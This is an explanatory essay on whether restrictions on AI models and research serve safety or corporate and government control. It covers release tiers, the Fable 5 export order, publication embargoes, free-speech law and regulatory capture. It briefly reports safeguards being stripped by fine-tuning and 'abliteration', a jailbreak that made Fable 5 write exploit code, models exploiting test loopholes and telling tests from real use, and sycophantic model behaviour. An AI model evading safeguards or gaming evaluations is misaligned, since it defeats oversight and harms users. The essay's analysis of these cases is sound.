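# AI safety, censorship and capture: whether restrictions on open models and research serve safety or control

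## How AI models are released, tested and restricted

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether through misuse or malfunction. It includes laboratory research, tests before release, limits on what a model will answer and who may use it, and legislation. Many of these measures withhold something, such as an answer, a research result or a downloadable model file. Critics argue that safety has therefore become an excuse for censorship, or a way for the largest companies to protect their position. Defenders reply that some capabilities are too dangerous to hand out freely, and that nobody can take back a model after publishing it.

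Much of the disagreement depends on how a model gets from a data centre to its users and who makes the decisions along the way.

### Training

Suppose a company is building a general-purpose model called Heron, which will write text and code and operate a computer. The engineers collect and clean an enormous amount of material from the internet, then train the model on it for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

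Heron is a network of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. When Heron makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, and by the end they hold what the model has learned. The product of all that spending is therefore a very large file, and whoever has a copy and enough hardware can run Heron without the company's help.

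At this point Heron has broad knowledge but often responds inappropriately. The company then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning can make a model better at reading X-rays, and developers also use it to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can use the same technique to undo those refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training without noticing.

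A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another, so keeping the stronger model's weights secret does not prevent it. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art one. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, leading American companies withhold the weights of even their older models partly because they fear distillation. This concern is at least as much about commercial interests as about safety.

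Outsiders see very little of this process. The company knows what data it used, what went wrong in development and how Heron did on internal tests, and it chooses how much to disclose. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are decent reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets and making the model harder to attack, but add that doing so can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A university cannot simply repeat the work to check it, because a training run costs too much.

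### Tests and safeguards

Before release, the company evaluates Heron. Different evaluations measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold when testers try to break them (red-teaming). Many use a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a scoring rule. A recent example is DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its 600 chemistry questions as dual-use, meaning that the answers could serve either good or bad ends. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when the models had recognised a question as potentially dual-use, they answered it in most cases.

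The benchmark alone cannot show whether those numbers are alarming, because a correct answer to an ambiguous chemistry question is not in itself a harm. Somebody has to decide how much help is too much. Scale withholds the questions because models learn widely circulated tests, which inflates their scores. This is sound practice, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the questions are any good.

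Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. This could happen even if everyone involved in the evaluation was honest.

The company mostly decides what happens after a bad result. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable, often with tighter restrictions once a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer of Heron would usually write the threshold, run the test and judge whether Heron had crossed it. US law does not change this much. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new frontier model before other trusted partners get it, but explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes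 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in November that would make such reviews mandatory. The European Union's AI Act already goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks" to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents.

The company then adds safeguards. Fine-tuning can build refusals into the model's weights. The company can also run classifiers, separate programs that label requests and answers and block those that look harmful, and it can check who its customers are. Every classifier has a threshold, and a stricter one catches more dangerous requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests treated as harmful. These errors can disrupt important work. In July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library of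 open models, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's own investigators, whose work resembled an attack. The investigators turned to open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A Heron user in the same position would see the refusal but not the threshold that caused it or the company's evidence for choosing that threshold.

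### Closed, open-weight and fully open release

The company must now decide how to let people use Heron. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes release as a scale with six levels, and Bengio and colleagues divide it into seven. Each step from closed to open moves some power from the developer to the user, so the steps in between matter, even though people usually argue about "open" against "closed".

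| Form of release | What users can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Control all use | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through an app or website | Monitor, filter, update, ban users, withdraw the model | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | The same | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
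| API access with fine-tuning | Also customise the model through the developer's service | The same, and monitor the fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Publish new versions and set licence terms | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it | Publish new versions and set licence terms | BLOOM (BigScience) |
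| Fully open | Use, study and alter all of it without restriction | Publish new versions | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

The first four rows describe what people call closed models. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives GPT-NeoX as its example of a fully open model. Journalists and companies often use "open source" for anything in the last three rows. This is misleading because someone who has only the weights can run and modify a model but cannot reproduce it from scratch without the training data and code.

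The company has more control over Heron if the model is closed, because every request then goes to computers the company runs. It can log the request, connect it to an account, run it past a classifier, refuse it and ban the sender. It can also replace the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

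If Heron is open-weight, the requests run on other people's machines and the company never sees them. Users can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs, and can remove the refusals by altering the weights. One way of doing this is called "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching Hugging Face for that term. Hugging Face can take down a page, which will stop many casual users, but it cannot delete copies already made. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms. They cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes in breach of their licence. Developers can also embed identifying signals in a model to trace models derived from it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these signals as harder to maintain once the weights are public.

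Clever prompts get round the safeguards of closed models as well, and thieves could steal closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Many users want open weights for the same reasons that safety officers dislike them. A hospital can use an open model while keeping its patients' records on its own machines. A researcher can examine its internals and repeat an experiment next year without worrying that the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

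In deciding whether and how to release Heron, a careful developer would consider marginal risk, the risk that release adds to what existing tools already allow. It would also consider which option is most profitable. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an early comparison of developers' disclosures, attributes release decisions both to business strategy and to the developer's view of a model's usefulness and risks. Outsiders often cannot tell which consideration decided a release.

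### The parties

The frontier companies, especially OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offer most of their commercial models only as closed services. Their open-weight competitors are now mostly Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable, and cites a British government estimate from July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Open-weight models are also cheap, because any firm with servers can host them and the hosts compete on price. However, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published some weights, and when a public dispute over open weights began in July 2026, Google and Microsoft signed a letter defending them, while Anthropic did not.

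Governments have set up institutes to test AI models. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. By November 2026, CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Private evaluators such as Scale AI do some of the same work, but they can test a closed model before release only if its developer gives them access.

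Academic researchers mostly study models that they could not afford to build, so what they can investigate depends on how developers release them. Safety advocates include research groups and charities that press for stronger precautions. Not all of them oppose openness. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, want developers to open models in tiers as evidence of safety accumulates, and staff of both the Center for AI Safety and Hugging Face helped write the paper by Casper and colleagues. Civil libertarians and competition campaigners distrust the restrictions, for different reasons.

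### Four claims that often travel together

People who say that AI safety is really about control may mean that companies and governments use safety to suppress speech and research, that safety rules favour established companies, that safeguards control users more than they prevent harm, or that developers and officials help shape the evaluations that should check them. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other three were false.

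The claim about speech and research concerns what people may publish, study or ask. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, for example, argues that government restrictions endanger innovation and liberty more than open models endanger security. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights legally count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

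Whether rules favour incumbents depends on costs and markets. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Economists use the broader term "regulatory capture" when an industry bends public rules toward its own interests. A rule could do this without silencing anybody, while a rule that applied only to the largest developers could spare every small competitor and still stop valuable research.

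The complaint about safeguards is the easiest of the four to measure, at least in principle, by checking how many harmful requests a classifier stops, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how easily a determined person can bypass it. Even if an evaluation is honest, a classifier built in response to it might still regularly block chemistry students' harmless questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the United States should accept AI's high-stakes outputs only with verifiable evidence, not on trust in institutions. Biased testing could also cause nearly the opposite problem to censorship, leaving the public with too little warning and too few restrictions. After officials at the American testing centre began reporting informally to a White House office, some critics feared that the administration would tone down the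 centre's findings to please the technology industry.

A restriction can protect people even if OpenAI or Anthropic would profit from it, so a company's motive does not settle whether the restriction works. The arrangement that allows Heron's developer to cut off somebody planning a biological attack also allows it to charge for every request and to cut off a competitor. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies calling for a slower pace have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". Even when a restriction does protect people, a measure less convenient for the company might have protected them at least as well.

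## What counts as censorship and what counts as closed research

The law treats a prosecutor who threatens a publisher very differently from a company that keeps its training methods secret, and the two acts need different remedies. Both leave the public knowing less, and people often call both censorship.

In the narrow sense, censorship is a government's use of its power to compel to suppress expression, such as a book or a research paper. This sense matters most in American constitutional law, because the First Amendment restrains governments but generally not private companies. Calling something censorship does not settle whether it is justified. For example, most countries ban the publication of child abuse images, and hardly anyone wants to lift the ban.

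In the broad sense, any powerful body can censor. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, counts private pressure groups as well as governments. This definition has some merit, since a writer banned by every large platform is not much better off than one silenced by law. But without some limit, it makes every editor who rejects an article a censor. A reasonable limit is that a private body censors only when it stops people from speaking, or from hearing a willing speaker, and they have no practical alternative.

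Both definitions of censorship involve one party restricting another, so a company that withholds its own results isn't censoring anyone. It is doing closed research, which means keeping back the results, methods or materials that outsiders would need to check the work or build on it. Closed research can harm science more than much censorship does, but the usual remedy is a duty to disclose, which involves a government telling somebody what to say.

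Contracts with outside researchers are harder to classify. Suppose a company lets a university study its model on the condition that it approves any paper before publication. The company then controls other people's findings. If the university cannot do the same study on a comparable model, the arrangement is both censorship in the broad sense and closed research. Often the risk of losing an account or being sued deters researchers without any enforcement, which is why some researchers want legal protection for good-faith testing.

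When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the user can still go to a library, ask another model and publish whatever they like. The developer has only decided what its own product will say. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this decision is protected speech. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, to claim that a developer exercises editorial control, much as a newspaper does, when it chooses training data and guardrails. If he is right, a law forcing a model to answer would raise a bigger First Amendment problem than the refusal. A refusal becomes censorship in the narrow sense if a government demanded it. It comes closer to the broad sense when every leading model refuses the same lawful question. Users can hardly object to restrictions they cannot see, such as Fable 5's hidden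 limits on AI development work.

### Three decisions to withhold

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could plausibly continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released bigger versions in May and August while it and outside partners looked for signs of abuse. On 5 November it published the full model, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

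OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model was closed research and not censorship on either definition, because nobody outside the company lost the freedom to say or build anything. It is less clear whether the delay achieved much. The lack of misuse might mean that the danger was never serious, or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The best evidence about the value of the secrecy is a full-size replica that two computer scientists at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released in August 2019. They put the cost at about $50,000, and their release shows that the secrecy held back capable outsiders for about six months.

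OpenAI gave a different kind of explanation in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Its technical report included many test scores but omitted the model's size, architecture, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, but he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. OpenAI planned to give more details to third parties who could advise on the trade-off between these concerns and openness, but it set no date for publishing them. Two months later, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2.

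In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that "strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. They said the main reason was competition. One employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, and another describing vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, which might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers about security flaws, and said it gave affected companies a chance to fix them before publication. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

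The DeepMind case is closer to censorship in the broad sense, because the company stopped particular researchers from publishing their findings. But DeepMind had paid for the work, and the researchers could leave for a university, so "closed research" describes most of the case better. The alleged blocking of the Gemini paper is more troubling than an embargo on a training technique. If the employee's account is accurate, the company withheld safety information to protect its reputation, which is almost the reverse of using safety as an excuse for secrecy.

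### The case for keeping some knowledge back

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard because an attacker could use it directly. A general idea can be hazardous even without the details, because it can prompt a capable person to start working on it. An attention hazard arises when the facts are already public but a warning draws attackers' attention to the ones that matter.

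Anyone who accepts the category of information hazards has a reason to publish some findings only in part. For example, a laboratory could announce that its model gives useful help with a class of pathogens without printing the prompts and answers. But Bostrom notes that making exceptions to norms of open inquiry could weaken those norms, which he treats as an information hazard of its own. He does not conclude that secrecy should be the normal policy.

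Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), ask whether publishing research helps attackers more than it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have made the discovery anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. Publication helps defenders only if somebody then looks for a fix, a fix exists, and it can reach the people who need it.

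When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, the manufacturer can often write a patch that millions of computers install, so computer security developed a strong norm of disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply adopting that norm. If a paper shows how to generate convincing propaganda, no company can send every reader a patch. Defenders might need new laws or habits, which take years, while attackers can start at once. This is a reason to consider each discovery separately, but it does not show that AI research favours attackers in general. Shevlane and Dafoe do not try to measure whether any particular model helps attackers more than defenders.

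One good reply from critics of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check withheld work. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included the company's own analysis of whether test questions had leaked into the training data, but readers could not see the data to check it. Outsiders also cannot test a claim that something is too dangerous to publish without the material the developer is withholding. Mistakes can therefore persist for a long time even when everyone is honest.

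A company can have both safety and commercial reasons for the same secrecy, but we can guess from its behavior which it is acting on. A company mainly worried about misuse should withhold only the dangerous part, be willing to show that part to trustworthy people who are not competitors, and be able to say what would change its mind. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits this reasonably well, since it released the model in stages and worked with outside partners. Its handling of GPT-4 fits worse, since it withheld nearly everything about how it had built the model. A blanket six-month embargo on strategic papers looks like ordinary commercial secrecy, and the researchers who described it to the Financial Times mostly presented it that way.

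### Political demands on what models say

In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published a report accusing the Biden administration of using AI safety to censor. On 13 March 2025 the committee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had pressed them to make AI systems suppress lawful speech. The letters gave the companies two weeks to respond but did not order any of them to change its model.

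Jordan's theory describes a real form of censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship, although the commission called it advice. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into doing so. To make such a case about AI, Jordan would need evidence that officials threatened companies. Funding research on bias or encouraging companies to test for it would not be a threat. A letter from a committee that can issue subpoenas also puts some pressure on its recipient.

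Officials fighting censorship can end up using their legal powers to object to political judgements. In July 2025, for example, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from four companies after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He presented the answers as possible consumer deception.

Later that month, on 23 July, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that developers should not build in. The order's stated reason was that ideological adjustments make models less accurate and reliable. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.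 A supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for removing its model.

A government has to choose what it buys, and the order says that Washington should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A company could ignore the order and keep every non-federal customer. But the Supreme Court has limited the conditions that governments can attach to their money. In 2013 it ruled that Congress could not require groups fighting HIV abroad to adopt the government's view of prostitution as a condition of funding. If an agency used a contract to change the answers a company's model gave the general public, the company could make a similar argument. Even if no agency demanded it, a developer that trains one model for everybody might change the public version, because that is cheaper than maintaining two.

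### What the government ordered in June 2026, and what it requested

The government's most forceful intervention concerned cybersecurity. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter.

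This order was binding, but it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening as the order, said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older ones, could reproduce the demonstration.

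If that is right, the marginal risk was very low. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government published no analysis that would allow a comparison of the two views. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told members of Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When they asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing centre, according to S&P Global. Anthropic says the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

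Commerce regularly uses private "is informed" letters to tell chip companies that they need a licence to supply particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling the company out. Others thought Anthropic had invited the ban. Official statements and articles by Anthropic and its chief executive used words about risk, regulation or restrictions about eight times as often as OpenAI's did, according to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

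The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the jailbreak was a good candidate for disclosure to the developer because Anthropic could fix it for every user at once.

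Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. An unnamed source said the reason was security and that the model's capabilities were similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed the next day that the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The company complained that this kind of process keeps good tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, and said it should not become the default. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

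Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. Axios described the partners as "government-approved", and other press reports said officials approved customers one at a time. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. If officials could veto customers, the arrangement was close to a licensing requirement, although no law established one.

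A request can have the force of an order, as the Rhode Island booksellers discovered. OpenAI might have taken the request that way, since it had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best models. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order, and the company criticised the process publicly, which a badly frightened company might not have done. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that officials "asked", which is the right word unless evidence of a threat comes out.

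Neither episode was closed research in the sense used here, because the government was restricting access to a product and OpenAI published evaluations of its model at the same time. It is harder to say whether the Fable order was censorship. The state used legal force, but as far as anyone has shown, it was targeting the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, not their opinions. That resembles a restriction on a powerful tool more than a ban on a book, even though millions of people lost a source of lawful information. The procurement order is nearly the opposite case, because it is explicitly concerned with ideology but has much weaker legal force.

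The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* argues that a government able to delay releases could use that power to make models repeat its version of the truth, and that only an open training process could prove it had not. There is no sign that either company changed a political answer to get its model released, but this is hard to rule out when the letters are secret, and a future administration would have the same method available. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and objected that the letter did not come from such a process.

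A court might have clarified some of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company, said in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case once access returned.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether letting a foreign national use a model counts as exporting it, and finds the government's position weak. Under the export rules, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might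 use enough of those answers to distil the model. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its machine-readable version. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version as an export. Handing over the weights probably would count as releasing technology, so open-weight developers face a different legal problem.

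### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The best-known precedent also began with an export control. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The government classed encryption as a controlled export and refused him permission to publish either. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts what happened next.

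Bernstein sued and won. A district court held that the paper and the program were both speech, and that requiring him to get permission first was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed on narrower grounds. It distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations, so the panel held that Snuffle's source code was expressive even though it could also run a machine. The panel expressly excluded object code from its ruling.

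The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government settled and let Bernstein publish. The decision therefore has no binding force, although it made "code is speech" a slogan in Silicon Valley. But other courts took up its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code. A publisher can still lose when the First Amendment covers the code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

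Rozenshtein thinks that weights usually fall outside the First Amendment. A skilled engineer can read a short program and understand the idea, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. People mainly distribute weights so that computers can run them. To answer the claim that weights at least convey information about themselves, he borrows the point that giving somebody a padlock is not normally speech, even though a padlock also teaches people how padlocks work. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights.

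There are several arguments against this conclusion. Paradis (2024) takes *Moody* to mean that regulating language models raises serious First Amendment questions. Barthold's argument about editorial choices supports the same view, because a developer's decisions about data and behaviour end up in the weights, even if nobody can read them there. Barthold also appeals to the public's right to receive information, an argument Rozenshtein partly accepts. A government could not ban a video game by pointing out that the disc contains only object code, and a ban on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use a model. But Rozenshtein replies that most users can reach a model through a hosted service, so they don't need the weights. This reply is weaker for researchers who do need them.

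The most important recent decision concerns files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute these files to residents who are not licensed or registered manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, challenged the law. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the company's claim that all computer code is protected expression. The judges wrote that some code communicates ideas, but some works like a car engine, and building an engine is not inherently expressive. They ruled that code can qualify for protection but that the company had not supplied enough facts to show that its own files did, as Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains.

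The company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that two appeals courts now disagree about when a judge should consider code's practical function (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, and a judge considers its function later, when deciding whether the government's restriction is justified. The Third Circuit considers function first, and the publisher of functional code must show that the code is expressive before the government has to justify the restriction.

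The difference between the circuits could decide a case about model weights. A developer in the Sixth Circuit could argue that its weights file conveys information to researchers who study how models work. If the court agreed, the government would have to defend its restriction with evidence, and a rule requiring permission before publication might count as a prior restraint. In the Third Circuit, the same developer could lose before the court examined whether the model was dangerous. Blackman and Flores also point out that gun files do nothing until somebody adds software, a printer and materials. A weights file also needs other software and hardware, although running a downloaded model is much easier than making a gun.

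None of these cases was about model weights, and none has tested the export rules' exception for software that is already widely available, which might protect an open-weight developer before a court reached the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on 25 November 2026, and by early December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case. Even if Defense Distributed won completely, the ruling would concern files that people designed by hand, and a court could still find that numbers produced by a training algorithm are different.

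## How safety rules could favour large companies

Some critics say safety rules are meant to hold back smaller competitors of OpenAI or Google, and they call this regulatory capture. Scholars of regulation define the term more strictly, which makes the charge harder to prove.

### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each customer a few dollars a year, so only the companies lobby. He thought control over the entry of new rivals was one of the main things industries wanted from government. One of his examples was state limits on the weight of lorries, which tended to be stricter where railways had more to lose from road haulage.

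In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why rules that benefit particular businesses often have sincere supporters too. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who had no legal competitors that day. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, with worried researchers as the Baptists and large companies as the bootleggers. But the researchers could be right about the risks even if large companies profit from the rules.

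*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars allege capture too easily. By its standard, an accuser must define the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute the definition, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Even then, the right response depends on how strong the capture is. The public would be better off without a strongly captured rule, while a weakly captured one still helps, but less than it should.

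A benefit to an incumbent does not prove regulatory capture on its own. Clinical trials are so expensive that they favour large drug companies, but few people conclude that anyone should be free to sell untested drugs. Such a benefit is a reason to look for other evidence of capture, such as a lobbyist's draft that ended up in the law, or a cheaper rule that would have protected patients equally well.

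### How a rule can help an incumbent

The simplest way safety rules could favour large companies is through fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every developer of general-purpose models to pay for audits and record-keeping, which cost $2 million a year whatever the developer's size. Now suppose the legislature exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
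|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the law could ruin the smallest company but would barely affect the largest, which might even welcome it because $2 million is a small cost for eliminating a competitor. With the exemption, only the big companies pay, which puts them at a very slight disadvantage.

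The exemption creates a different problem for companies just below the threshold. If the company with $499 million in revenue signs another $2 million contract, it crosses the threshold and must spend the full $2 million on compliance, as much as the contract brings in. With a profit margin of 20%, it would need about $10 million in extra sales to recover that cost. Some companies would put off growing or move sales into a subsidiary. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counts affiliates' revenue to prevent such transfers. A legislature could also phase in the duties as revenue rises.

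Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any customers would be exempt, even if it had trained one of the world's most capable models. An exempt company might still have to pay for an audit if its corporate customers insisted on one.

Licensing could be a much bigger barrier, because a company without a licence cannot legally operate, however much it spends. Waiting for a decision also hurts a start-up that is running out of money more than it hurts a company that already sells products. If officials base the standard on what leading companies do now, a newcomer with a different but equally safe method may have trouble qualifying.

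Holding developers liable for modified versions of their models favours closed developers over open ones, whatever their size, because an open-weight developer would have to pay for harm done by versions it cannot monitor or stop. This liability might be justified if modified models are dangerous enough, but it would still push companies to keep their weights secret.

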